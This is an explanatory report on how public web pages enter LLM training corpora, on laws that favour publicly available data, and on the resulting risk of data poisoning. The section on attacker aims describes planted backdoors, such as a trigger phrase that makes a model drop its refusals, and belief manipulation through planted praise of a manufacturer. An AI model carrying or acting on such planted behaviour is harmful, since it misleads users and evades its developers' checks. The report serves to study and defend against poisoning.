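# Laws that favour public web data for AI training, and the risk of data poisoning

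## How web pages become training data, and what poisoning is

A large language model is a program that generates text. Developers train it to do this by adjusting it until it predicts well what comes next in an enormous collection of existing text, called the training corpus. They take most of that text from the public web, and many laws let them copy and train on material because it is publicly accessible, no matter who wrote it or why. Publicly available data ordinarily means anything a person can reach on the web without a login, a payment or special permission, though statutory definitions vary.

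Anyone can publish on the web, including people who want a future model to favour their product, repeat their government's account of a war or misbehave on command. Data poisoning means deliberately placing content in a training corpus so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wishes. Laws that encourage developers to train on web pages anyone can write may also help attackers, depending partly on how those pages get into a model.

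### From web page to model

A page about pruning apple trees on a hobbyist's website, with readers' comments underneath, can enter a corpus only if a crawler copies it. A crawler is software that follows links and saves the pages it finds, and a crawl is one large-scale round of this copying. Large AI companies run their own crawlers, while open projects mostly rely on Common Crawl, a non-profit that maintains the largest open archive of copied pages. Its newest crawl, announced in *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), ran from 6 to 19 November and collected 2.20 billion pages from 34.2 million registered domains. The crawler was visiting about 35% of the addresses (767.9 million) for the first time.

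No crawler can copy everything, so its operator has to decide which pages come first. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026) explains that Common Crawl decides mainly by harmonic centrality, a score that is high for sites that can be reached from the rest of the web in few clicks. Across 5.65 million hosts (roughly, websites), Ostendorff found practically no relationship between how fully Common Crawl had covered a host and the share of its pages that a strong quality filter kept (rank correlation −0.08). The pruning page's chance of being crawled therefore depends mainly on whether well-connected sites link to the hobbyist's site. If the crawler misses the page, no later step can bring it back. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris et al., 2026) makes this point about all corpora that start from Common Crawl, including C4, FineWeb and Dolma.

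What happens after the crawl differs between developers, and commercial ones seldom publish the details. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, does publish them. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe step by step how they built Dolma 3, the corpus behind the institute's Olmo 3 models. They began with 104 of Common Crawl's archives, running up to the end of 2024, and ended with a small fraction of the documents in them. (A document here is the text of one captured page.)

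| Stage | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Common Crawl archives | 252.6 billion |
| After rule-based and English-language filters | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Used in pretraining | 3.15 billion |

Before any filtering, an extraction program removes the code, menus and layout that make up most of a saved page, leaving the readable text. For the pruning page, that text is the article and, quite often, the comments, since both are in the same file.

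The next rules are crude. One removes pages whose addresses are on a blocklist of spam and adult sites. Others remove documents that are very short or very long, contain too many symbols, repeat themselves or use common spam phrases. A small language-identification program then keeps only documents in English, so a Polish translation of the pruning advice would be removed. Together these steps removed 84.6% of the collection.

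Removing duplicates shrank it again by three quarters, mostly because Common Crawl visits the same sites repeatedly. When several versions of a document were nearly identical, Ettinger and colleagues kept the most recently crawled one. If the hobbyist corrects a sentence between two crawls, or somebody else slips one in, the changed version is kept. Many of the removed documents were copies of ones that remained, so the fall from 252.6 billion documents to 9.7 billion makes the process look more selective than it is.

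The next step is a quality filter, software that scores each document. Ettinger and colleagues trained theirs to tell ordinary web text from a set of preferred examples, which included chatbot conversations and answers from a forum where people explain things simply. They sorted the corpus into 24 topics and each topic into 20 tiers by score. Low tiers are left out and high tiers are repeated, so a page that scores well can count for several pages. In one illustration, the bottom 40% of documents are removed and the top 5% appear seven times each.

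Ostendorff uses "quality" to mean a classifier's estimate of how useful a text will be for training, and notes that this is only a stand-in for later test results. The score does not measure whether the advice on apple trees is correct, though it may reflect this by accident. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) add in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that such filters judge whole documents and are not designed to detect hostile insertions. They may still catch a clumsy insertion, but probably not a fluent paragraph in a decent article.

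The resulting pool held 9.31 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to the dataset card for the Allen Institute for AI's *Dolma 3 Pool*, 9.67 billion of its 9.97 billion documents came from Common Crawl. Ettinger and colleagues drew a training mix of 5.93 trillion tokens from this pool, of which 76.1% was Common Crawl text, 13.6% academic PDFs and 6.9% computer code. Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks supplied 0.04%. Graf and colleagues put Common Crawl's share of DCLM and FineWeb, two other widely used open corpora, at 100%. They also caution that crawlers at the major AI companies may differ in scope, frequency and filtering. Dolma 3 is therefore a better guide to how the process works than to the exact proportions inside a commercial model.

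The model starts learning in pretraining. It processes the corpus piece by piece, predicts each next token and slightly adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, whenever the prediction is off. The pruning page leaves a few tiny adjustments among billions of weights, and no stored copy that anyone could later look up and delete. Olmo 3 then went through a shorter stage called midtraining, on 100 billion tokens that the team had chosen to strengthen mathematics, coding and question answering. Most of these tokens came from purpose-built datasets, but 22.5% were again Common Crawl text, this time from the higher-scoring part.

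Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant or agent. Developers show the model examples of good answers, train it to prefer the better of two responses, and reward it for solving problems. They build the datasets for this themselves or take them from other developers, so a stranger's web page is much less likely to get in directly. Post-training still matters for poisoning because it can hide or weaken what the model learned earlier.

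### What an attacker might want

In their survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) distinguish poisoning, which happens during training, from attacks on a finished model, such as feeding it a deceptive input. They give two reasons why large models are exposed to poisoning. The first is that their training corpora are too large for anyone to inspect document by document. The second is that a large model has enough capacity to absorb a handful of odd examples without getting noticeably worse at anything else, so planted behaviour can stay dormant while the model passes its ordinary tests.

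Attackers may have three aims. The first is to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a model might refuse dangerous requests unless the user includes a certain phrase. The second is belief manipulation, which needs no trigger and changes what a model generally says about a subject. Graf and colleagues showed this on a small scale by mixing invented praise of one aircraft manufacturer into pretraining text. Their models then rated favourable statements about that manufacturer as more likely than the same statements about its rival. The third is to degrade a model's output, for example by flooding programming sites with faulty code so that a future model writes worse programs.

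These aims can overlap. For example, an attacker might plant a backdoor that degrades a model's output by making it produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appears. Researchers often test this combination because gibberish is easy to measure, but a method that works for gibberish may not work equally well for changing a model's account of an election.

Poisoning also requires intent. The web is full of errors, advertising and propaganda that people wrote for other people, and models learn from all of it. A false claim about apple trees is merely bad data if the hobbyist sincerely believes it, but it is poison if a seller of pruning tools planted it for models to learn. Nobody can tell the two apart from the text alone, which is all a filter has to work with.

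### Learning from a page and looking it up

A chatbot can also repeat a web page that its model was never trained on. Many chatbots search the web when a user asks a question and give the pages they find to the model, which uses them to write its answer. This is called retrieval, and it means a manipulated page can mislead a chatbot on the day it goes online. A page takes far longer to reach a model through training. Olmo 3 came out in late 2025, but the web pool for its pretraining could not include anything that first appeared online that year.

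An attacker who poisons training data has to wait longer for an effect, but the effect also lasts longer. A retrieved page has influence only while it stays online and the search system keeps choosing it. Once a model has learned something from a page, taking the page down does not undo what it learned. As Zhao and colleagues point out, planted biases and backdoors persist across deployments, so every product that a company builds on the model inherits them.

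Influence through training is also harder to detect. When a chatbot retrieves a page, the chatbot can link to that page or its operator can find it in a log. An answer from the model's weights comes with no such record of its sources. The Allen Institute for AI releases its entire training corpus, which lets researchers search for where a claim might have come from, but few developers do this.

The largest difference is in how hard the damage is to repair. An operator can block a bad page from retrieval in minutes, but Graf and colleagues note that a developer may have to retrain a model from scratch to be sure of removing something from its weights. Ettinger and colleagues spent about 47 days on base training alone for the larger Olmo 3 model, which is modest in size by commercial standards, and used 1,024 high-end processors for most of that time. Other remedies take less computation. In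 Graf and colleagues' experiments, ordinary post-training wiped out most of the planted preference in the larger models, although these were all much smaller than commercial models. However, further training can hide a behaviour without removing it, and a developer who does not know a backdoor's trigger has no simple way to check whether the backdoor is still there.

When a chatbot repeats a planted story, it may have learned the story in training or just found it through a search. Only the first is data poisoning in the sense used here, so an investigator has to switch search off, or otherwise separate the two, before drawing conclusions about the training data.

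### What robots.txt does

Website owners have some say over crawling, usually through robots.txt, a text file at the top level of a site that names crawlers and lists which parts of the site each may copy. Martijn Koster devised the convention in 1994, and *RFC 9309* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues, 2022) made it a formal internet specification. If two rules conflict, the more specific one applies. If a site has no robots.txt file, crawlers may copy everything.

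Compliance with robots.txt is technically voluntary. Koster and colleagues write that crawlers are "requested to honor" the rules, that the rules "are not a form of access authorization", and that a site that needs to keep visitors out should use a proper security measure such as a password. Reputable crawlers generally do comply. Common Crawl explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions* how site owners can use the file to block its crawler, CCBot, and its example of a complete ban is two lines long. Anyone can still read a page covered by such a ban, so a page can be publicly available and off limits to crawlers at the same time. The ban's legal weight varies by country.

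Robots.txt does very little to defend against poisoning, because it records whether a site's owner wants the content copied and doesn't show whether that content is trustworthy. An attacker who sets up a website for models to learn from will allow crawling, which is also the default. An attacker who plants content on other people's sites depends on whether the owners allow crawling, and those owners' choices can change the mix of content left to crawl.

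### The claim as a chain

The attack surface of a system is the set of points at which an outsider can influence it. To say that laws favouring public data enlarge the attack surface of AI models, and that this matters in practice, is to make four claims in a row:

1. The law steers developers to publicly available data. It may have little effect if they would train on the open web anyway, because nothing else is as large or as cheap.
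2. That data is easier for adversaries to write to than the alternatives. This is doubtful wherever the alternative is, say, a licensed copy of a forum that anyone can join.
3. What adversaries write survives into training. Crawlers may miss it, and extraction or filtering may remove it.
4. It changes the model. There may be too little of it to matter, or post-training may undo the effect.

The chain breaks if any one link fails, as online advertising shows. Anyone with a budget can use automated ad sales to place text on thousands of respectable websites. But Common Crawl saves a page's code before the ads load. Graf and colleagues checked the captured pages and found empty ad slots, with no text for a model to learn from.

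## Which laws favour publicly available data

Computer-misuse law may forbid a developer from fetching the page about pruning apple trees, copyright law may forbid copying its text, and privacy law may forbid using the names and personal details in it. Some of these laws set a condition that an open page meets automatically and a closed source meets only with permission or payment. Although none of these laws requires training on the open web, such conditions could encourage developers to use text that strangers can write.

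### Access: whether there is a gate

In the United States, the main access law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking statute from 1986. It criminalises obtaining information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. Courts disagreed for years about whether breaking a website's terms of use was enough to violate the Act.

The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database that he was allowed to use for his work. The Court held that he did not violate the Act, because people exceed their authorised access only when they enter areas of a system that are off limits to them. His improper motive did not matter.

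The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applied this to web pages in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022). LinkedIn, a professional network, had told the analytics company hiQ to stop copying public profiles from its site, and invoked the Act. Because the court was ruling on a temporary order, it concluded only that copying profiles anyone could open without a password probably did not violate the Act. The trial court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the companies settled. A scraper that does not violate the Act can therefore still be liable for breach of contract, at least if it has agreed to the site's terms.

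Daniel Castro calls this the "gates up" approach in *How Rules for Publicly Available Data Are Shaping the Future of AI*, a March 2026 paper from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. Castro directs ITIF's Center for Data Innovation. He cites a second statute, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing paywalls, logins and similar controls to reach copyrighted works.

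Both statutes favour publicly readable pages over restricted ones. A developer may fetch the pruning page and every comment under it, but a developer who broke through a subscriber login to get the same text could face claims under both statutes. This distinction depends on who can read the page, so it makes no difference whether anyone can also write on it.

### Fair use in the United States

Training a model involves copying works many times, and copyright reserves copying to the owner. US law has no special exception for training, so developers rely on fair use, a general defence. Courts weigh four factors in deciding whether a use is fair: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the market for it. Public availability is not one of the four, although judges may consider other factors.

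Two judges in the Northern District of California ruled on language models in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had bought millions of printed books, removed their bindings and scanned them, and had downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate libraries. Judge William Alsup found that training on the books was fair use and "exceedingly transformative", and that scanning the purchased books was also fair use, but that keeping the pirated copies in a permanent, general-purpose library was not fair use.

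Alsup went further, calling piracy of otherwise available copies "inherently, irredeemably infringing" even if a developer trains on the copies and immediately discards them. He added that the case did not depend on that rule. The passage appears in *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025), a post on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a site that follows AI lawsuits. Anthropic later settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion.

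Anyone could download from those pirate libraries for free, so *Bartz* does not support the idea that public availability makes copying lawful. The ruling favours lawful acquisition, and buying second-hand paperbacks was legally safer than downloading free copies from those libraries.

Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria of the Northern District of California also ruled for the developer, but his reasoning was nearly the opposite. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. Chhabria wrote that training on protected works without permission would probably be illegal in most cases, because a model can flood the market with competing works and so weaken the incentive to write new ones. The authors lost because they presented no evidence of this "market dilution", and the ruling affects only their rights. The Authors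 Guild (2025), which represents writers, reads it as a win for Meta on technical grounds only. The law professor Matthew Sag (2026) gives the warning less weight, pointing out in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* that the passage on dilution was not needed for the result and so binds nobody.

Neither judge ruled on crawled web pages. Alsup expressly left aside any copies that Anthropic might have made of blog posts and similar material. Chhabria noted that about two thirds of the training data for Llama 1 and 2 came from Common Crawl, but Books3, a pirated collection, was the only source in that data that contained any of the disputed works.

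The Third Circuit ruled against a developer on 29 September 2026. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the decision as the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. ROSS Intelligence had built a legal search engine to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos and took many of the questions in them from Westlaw's headnotes, the short summaries that editors place above a judgment. Writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) held that this was not fair use, because ROSS wanted to compete directly and used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose. The judge also noted that ROSS's tool was not generative AI, since it only returned passages from existing judgments.

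The Copyright Alliance, which speaks for rights holders, sees the *Thomson Reuters* ruling as a threat to chatbot developers, as shown by the title of its post by Madigan (2026), *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect parties to test the ruling's reach almost immediately.

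As of November 2026, the pending case most likely to address web pages is the combined litigation by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft in New York. On 1 September, the US Department of Justice filed a statement in that case arguing that training is fair use. Sag agrees with most of the statement but notes that the judge is free to ignore it. It also may not reflect a settled government view, since Fischer and Flynn (2026) report in *Scoop* that the filing surprised key agencies.

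US copyright law has no rule favouring public pages, but developers have practical reasons to prefer them. Buying books costs money, pirating them can cost far more, and using a competitor's database risks a lawsuit. Public pages are free, and none of these rulings forbids copying them.

### Mining exceptions and the force of an opt-out

Other legislatures have written copyright exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to find patterns. The EU's 2019 copyright directive has two. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions mine works for scientific research, and a contract cannot override this exception. Article 4 lets anyone mine works for any purpose unless the owner has expressly reserved that right. *A Deeper Look into the EU Text and Data Mining Exceptions* (Margoni and Kretschmer, 2022) describes Article 4 as changing the default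 from opt-in to opt-out, so developers may copy works until the owner objects.

Both articles require lawful access to the work. Under the directive's preamble, content that is freely available online meets this condition, and so does content accessed through a subscription. The pruning page therefore qualifies without payment, while a newspaper archive qualifies once the developer has paid for access.

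The directive also permits less than it appears to. Rosati (2025), in *Copyright Exceptions and Fair Use Defences for AI Training*, stresses that the lack of an opt-out does not by itself make copying lawful, because the other conditions still apply. One is the three-step test of international copyright law, which limits exceptions to special cases that do not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm its owner. Rosati also argues that mining is only part of AI training, so an exception for mining cannot cover all of it.

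An opt-out that meets Article 4's requirements removes the work from the exception, so a commercial developer who copies the work needs a licence or another defence. The opt-out has no effect on research under Article 3.

Most of the litigation has been about the form an opt-out must take. For online content, the directive calls for a machine-readable reservation. According to Rosati, courts in Amsterdam and Hungary pointed to robots.txt as the appropriate means, while a court in Hamburg thought ordinary language would be enough, since crawlers can interpret it. It is also unclear who has to prove that an opt-out was adequate. The Amsterdam court put the burden on the rights owner, but Rosati would put it on the developer, since the developer is relying on the exception.

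The Hamburg case deals directly with a training dataset. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit that compiles open collections of links to captioned images, for downloading one of his photographs while building one. The picture agency that hosted the photograph prohibited automated copying in its terms of use. In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION, treating it as a research organisation under Article 3. Rosati objects that the court barely examined whether LAION qualified, and warns that commercial developers may team up with research bodies to get round opt-outs.

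Kneschke appealed and lost again in December 2025. The higher regional court held that Article 4 also protected LAION, because the agency's plain-language ban was not machine-readable by the standards of 2021, when LAION copied the picture. On this reasoning, an opt-out that fails today could succeed later with the same wording if crawlers become better at interpreting text. The court allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

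The EU has also tried to give opt-outs effect outside its borders. Article 53 of its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting opt-outs. Recital 106, which explains the law but is not binding, extends this to every provider on the EU market, wherever it trained the model. Constantin (2026), in *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight*, sees a direct conflict between the recital and the US government's position.

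In the United States, compliance with robots.txt is voluntary. In late 2025, Judge Sidney Stein, who presides over the OpenAI litigation, rejected an argument by the publisher Ziff Davis that ignoring robots.txt amounts to bypassing an access control. Stein compared the file to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass. In Germany, by contrast, the file may determine whether copying is lawful.

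Japan's Article 30-4, in force since 2019, is broader than either EU exception. It permits any use of a work, commercial or not, as long as the purpose is not for people to enjoy the thoughts or feelings expressed in the work. The article lists data analysis as an example. It has no opt-out and no express requirement of lawful access. Its main limit is that the use must not unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests.

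Section 244 of Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 permits copying for "computational data analysis", including for commercial use, and does not let copyright owners opt out. The user must have lawful access to the material, so bypassing a paywall is not allowed. With some exceptions, the section does not protect a user who knowingly works from an infringing copy.

The United Kingdom has the narrowest rule of these. Section 29A of its copyright act, added in 2014, allows people with lawful access to a work to copy it for computational analysis, but only for non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government proposed an exception similar to the EU's Article 4. The proposal drew more than 11,500 responses, and its opponents included well-known artists. In a March 2026 report, the government said it no longer preferred that option but did not choose another, so the 2014 rule stayed in place.

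### Privacy: whether public data count as personal

California's Consumer Privacy Act gives residents rights over their personal information, but its definition of that term excludes "publicly available information". This includes government records and anything a business has a reasonable basis to believe was lawfully made public by the person or by widely distributed media. Oregon has a similar exclusion.

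In *The 'paradox' of publicly available data*, US privacy lawyer Reynolds objects that such exclusions never expire. Even after a court expunges a minor conviction, a data broker that copied the record while it was public can keep selling it. Reynolds would make the exclusions provisional, so that privacy rights return once the reason for making the data public no longer applies.

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 has a similar but narrower exemption. The Act does not apply to personal data that the person concerned has made public, or that somebody else has made public under a legal duty. The Act's example is a woman who puts personal details on social media while blogging her views. The Act would still protect those details if a stranger posted them without a legal duty to do so. Under the timetable the Indian government published in November 2025, most of the Act's obligations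 begin in May 2027.

These exclusions favour public data. A developer who trains on customer records or private messages takes on duties such as notice and deletion, while much of the personal information on open web pages is exempt from these duties.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no such exclusion. A commenter's name under the pruning article is still personal data, so the developer needs a legal basis for using it. Developers usually invoke legitimate interest, under Article 6(1)(f). The developer must be pursuing a legitimate interest, need the data for it, and show that the interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it.

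The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, applied this test to AI models in its Opinion 28/2024. It accepted that legitimate interest can justify training, depending on the case. What people could reasonably expect depends on several circumstances, including whether the data were publicly available, which site they came from, what privacy settings it offered and whether people know that their data are online. The Board also listed precautions that can tip the balance in the developer's favour, such as excluding sites that use robots.txt to object to scraping, so an opt-out carries some weight in European privacy law too.

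In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package. A new Article 88c would confirm that developing and operating AI can be a legitimate interest, subject to the same balancing test and an unconditional right to object. The existing test applies unless the European Parliament and the Council, which represents member states' governments, adopt the change. Article 88c would make training easier but would not favour public sources, because it would cover a company's own customer data as much as the open web.

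### Preference and permission

The table sorts these rules by whether an open page gets better treatment than other material.

| Rule | Main condition | Position of open pages |
|---|---|---|
| US hacking and anti-circumvention statutes | No bypassing of a gate | Better than gated material |
| California and Oregon privacy exclusions | Reasonable belief that the data are lawfully public | Better than private data |
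| India's 2023 Act | The person, or someone under a legal duty, made the data public | Better than private data, within narrower limits |
| GDPR | Interest, necessity and balance | Availability is one factor |
| US fair use | Four factors, chiefly purpose and market effect | No formal advantage |
| EU Article 4 | Lawful access and no valid opt-out | Same as subscribed material |
| Japan's Article 30-4 | Purpose other than enjoyment; no unreasonable harm | No formal advantage |
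| Singapore's section 244 | Lawful access; no knowing use of pirated copies | Same as subscribed material |
| UK section 29A | Lawful access; non-commercial research | Same as subscribed material |

A rule that merely permits copying can still influence which data a developer chooses, because the developer doesn't have to seek or pay for permission. Chhabria's account of Meta in *Kadrey* shows how strong that incentive can be. Meta's head of generative AI had discussed spending up to $100 million on book licences, but the company gave up on licensing after it confirmed that a pirate library already held most of the works on offer from certain publishers. Open web pages are also free, and under most of the rules in the table they carry much less legal risk than pirated copies.

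### Authorship and integrity

A text planted to mislead future models may be among the items in a training corpus that raise the fewest legal problems. Suppose someone posts such a text as a comment under the pruning article. The page has no login, so access law is no obstacle to collecting the comment. The commenter owns the copyright and has no reason to opt out or sue. If the comment names nobody, privacy law does not apply.

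A few provisions come closer to addressing who wrote something or whether it is true. California's definition of personal information also excludes "lawfully obtained, truthful information that is a matter of public concern", but the data need not be truthful if a developer can rely on the separate exclusion for publicly available information. India's exclusion depends on who published the data, so it doesn't cover a profile posted by an impostor. In California and Oregon, a reasonable belief about who published the data is enough.

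The GDPR goes furthest, requiring personal data to be accurate. Developers who get the data from somewhere other than the person it describes must also generally tell that person the source, unless this would take disproportionate effort. These duties protect the people the data describes. They might help a hobbyist who is the subject of a false story, but they don't cover false stories about things such as apple trees.

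Article 3 of the EU copyright directive mentions integrity in the sense of server security, allowing owners to protect the networks and databases that host their works. Margoni and Kretschmer note that Article 4 seems to have no equivalent. They see more promise in Article 3's permission to keep copies for later verification, as one element of a transparent legal framework for AI. A researcher who has kept the corpus can later search it for planted documents.

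Europe also has one example of screening by source. Signatories to the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to keep their crawlers off websites that European courts or public authorities have recognised as persistently infringing copyright on a commercial scale. Regulators can evidently ask developers to avoid sites with a bad record, but so far they have done so for piracy and not for deception. Article 15 of the AI Act mentions data poisoning, but only as part of a security duty for high-risk systems, which does not determine what data developers may collect.

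### The safe-harbour proposal and its opponents

ITIF wants governments to go beyond scattered permissions and create a safe harbour, which would give developers legal certainty when they train on publicly available data. To qualify, a developer would have to:

- respect machine-readable opt-outs such as robots.txt;
- use automated tools to filter out sensitive personal information;
- disclose in general terms what types of data it trains on.

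ITIF argues that a model trained only on licensed news archives and academic journals would struggle with dialects, niche technical subjects and everyday cultural references. Developers also use open government statistics and scientific databases to check whether a model's answers are correct. ITIF also argues that if one country restricts public data, developers can train elsewhere, and that country ends up depending on foreign models.

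ITIF's evidence for the competitive claim is weak. It counts 40 notable models from US organisations in 2025, 15 from China and 3 from the EU, and suggests access to data may be one reason among others. The counts come from an April 2025 report, which cannot have covered the whole year. More importantly, the three economies differ in investment, computing power and much else, so the count cannot isolate the effect of data law.

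ITIF also wants regulators to focus on harmful outputs and leave training inputs alone, partly because it is difficult to remove a document's influence from a trained model. This may be a fair point about privacy, since a developer can filter what a chatbot reveals. For poisoning, however, the same difficulty is a reason to focus on inputs, because a planted document is easiest to catch before training and an output rule offers little help against a dormant backdoor.

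None of the three conditions concerns the reliability of a source. The paper does discuss hostile web pages, but as a danger to AI agents, which may follow hidden instructions on a page. It also supports cryptographic signatures that would let a crawler prove its identity to a website, but these would not require the website to prove anything about itself.

Those who want consent or licensing base their case on ownership. Rosati reviews the research, teaching and fair use defences in Europe, the United States, Singapore and South Korea and concludes that none fully covers unlicensed training, so developers will need licences. Chhabria called it "ridiculous" to suggest that adverse rulings would stop the technology, and expected companies that stand to earn billions to find a way to pay. Reynolds's objection to the privacy exclusions also belongs here, because accepting it would return some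 control to people whose data were once public.

The usual reply is that licensing cannot work at the scale of the web. Sag accepts that a market is developing for concentrated, valuable sources such as the forum site Reddit, but sees no prospect of one for the trillions of tokens that leading models need. The Justice Department also told the New York court that requiring paid licences would put US companies at a competitive disadvantage, according to *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief* (Albanese, 2026). The two book cases offer some evidence for each side. Meta found that publishers mostly did not hold the necessary rights, and only one of them named a price. But Alsup found that Anthropic let its talks with publishers lapse, and that another large technology company soon reached a deal with a publisher.

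These arguments are about money and control, and hardly involve poisoning. A consent rule would not keep out attackers, because they would give their consent. Individual licences might deter some of them, because a developer would have a contract with an identifiable party and could demand assurances about the content. A bulk licence from a forum that anyone can join gives much weaker protection.

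Stricter rules could also make matters worse. Margoni and Kretschmer argue that smaller European firms that cannot afford licences may train on cheaper data, which is often older, less accurate or biased. Others may buy models from countries with looser rules. They present this as plausible but do not measure it. If they are right, Europe would still import whatever was in the foreign training data, and the firms using those models would have little way to find out what that was.

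## How opt-outs and blocking change what is left to crawl

Copyright can influence what a model learns even when nobody sues. Levendowski (2018), in *How Copyright Law Can Fix Artificial Intelligence's Implicit Bias Problem*, argued that legal risk pushes developers towards "biased, low-friction data", meaning works that are easy to get and unlikely to provoke a lawsuit, even if they are flawed. The main example is a collection of 1.6 million emails between employees of Enron, a Texas energy company that collapsed amid a fraud investigation, which a US regulator put online in 2003. Some of the emails are still under copyright, but their writers are so unlikely to sue that researchers treat the collection as free to use. It became a standard dataset for training spam filters and similar tools, although Enron's staff were not typical of people who write email.

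Levendowski's other examples are Wikipedia, which anyone may reuse under its licence, and books old enough to be out of copyright. Both have their own biases. In a 2011 survey, only 8.5% of Wikipedia's editors were women, and the books mostly dated from before 1923.

Levendowski was writing about unintended bias, but planted text is also low-friction, because its author has no reason to opt out or sue. Low-friction sources that no longer change, such as the Enron emails and novels from 1910, may be biased, but they are much harder to poison than Wikipedia and the open web, which take in new text every day.

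Levendowski's remedy was to treat training as fair use, so that developers could copy good copyrighted sources as well as free ones. *Fair Learning*, an article in the Texas Law Review, similarly argued that broad access to training data would make AI systems "better, safer, and fairer". Fast Forward Labs' *bias mitigation using the copyright doctrine of fair use* (2017) accepted Levendowski's legal analysis but called the benefits overstated, since recent textbooks, for instance, might be no less biased than Wikipedia.

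If Levendowski is right, laws that favour public web data could dilute poisoned data, because developers could copy the work of careful publishers along with everyone else's. But this works only if careful publishers let crawlers in, and many no longer do.

### Who blocks AI crawlers

Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2026), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using labels from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that rates outlets by hand. They searched each site's robots.txt file for rules against 63 AI crawlers. Among sites with a valid file, 60.0% of the reputable ones completely barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. Misinformation sites were also less likely to have a file. Among all working sites, with or without a file, the figures are about 58% and 7%.

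Archived copies of the files show that the gap grew quickly. In September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced its training crawler, GPTBot, 23% of the reputable sites barred an AI crawler. That share rose to 50% by January 2024 and nearly 60% by May 2025. Over the same period, the share of misinformation sites that did so rose from 4.6% to 9.2%.

Since robots.txt is only a request, Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues also tested whether sites actively block AI crawlers. They requested each home page under a neutral name, then under the names of two Anthropic crawlers, and looked for sites that responded differently. The gap between reputable and misinformation sites disappeared for ClaudeBot, which 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites appeared to block. For Anthropic-AI, an older name, the figures were 18.0% and 10.2%. Of the sites that blocked both crawlers, nearly half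 of the reputable ones also barred both in robots.txt, but only one of the 56 misinformation sites did. Misinformation sites are therefore less open than their robots.txt files suggest, perhaps because a hosting or security service blocks crawlers for many of them without their owners having asked for it.

Popularity might explain part of the gap, because bigger sites have more staff and more to protect. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues compared the popularity of the sites in each group that bar AI crawlers. The two groups looked similar among roughly the 10,000 most visited sites and diverged below that, so they concluded that popularity alone does not explain the difference. This check is fairly weak. Four of the 14 misinformation sites they could reach in the top 10,000 (29%) barred an AI crawler, about three times the rate for misinformation sites in general, so popularity probably matters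 somewhat. They left the effects of an outlet's size and business model to future work.

*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found a similar gap using ratings from the same organisation. In September 2025, 55.4% of outlets with high factual reporting barred GPTBot, compared with 8.4% of those rated mixed and 3.7% of those rated low. In a separate test that did not use these ratings, the researchers sorted 15,200 sites by whether Democrats or Republicans shared their links. Among sites with a politically balanced audience, 18.5% barred GPTBot, compared with about 7% of sites with a strongly partisan audience on either side.

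The wider trend began in 2023. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) audited 14,000 web domains behind three large training corpora. Text counted as restricted if its site fully barred at least one major AI organisation's crawler. The restricted share rose from about 1% of tokens in mid-2023 to between 5% and 7% in April 2024, and for the largest sources it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% within a year. News sites, forums and social media drove most of the change, so Longpre and colleagues expected crawls that respect robots.txt to shift towards the websites of shops and organisations.

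Even so, most of the web remains open. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026) covers the 10,000 most visited sites on 25 November 2026. Of the 6,368 whose robots.txt file AnswerIndex could retrieve, 16.8% barred GPTBot and 17.8% barred CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler. (AnswerIndex had first published figures of about 25%, because it wrongly counted sites that refused to show the file as barring everyone.)

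Marketing copy is especially easy to crawl. Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, found that only 18 of 569 start-up companies' websites (3.2%) barred any AI training crawler. Mehri and colleagues have a commercial interest in the subject, because they run a company that measures how visible businesses are in AI answers, but the result is unsurprising because these sites are meant to be found.

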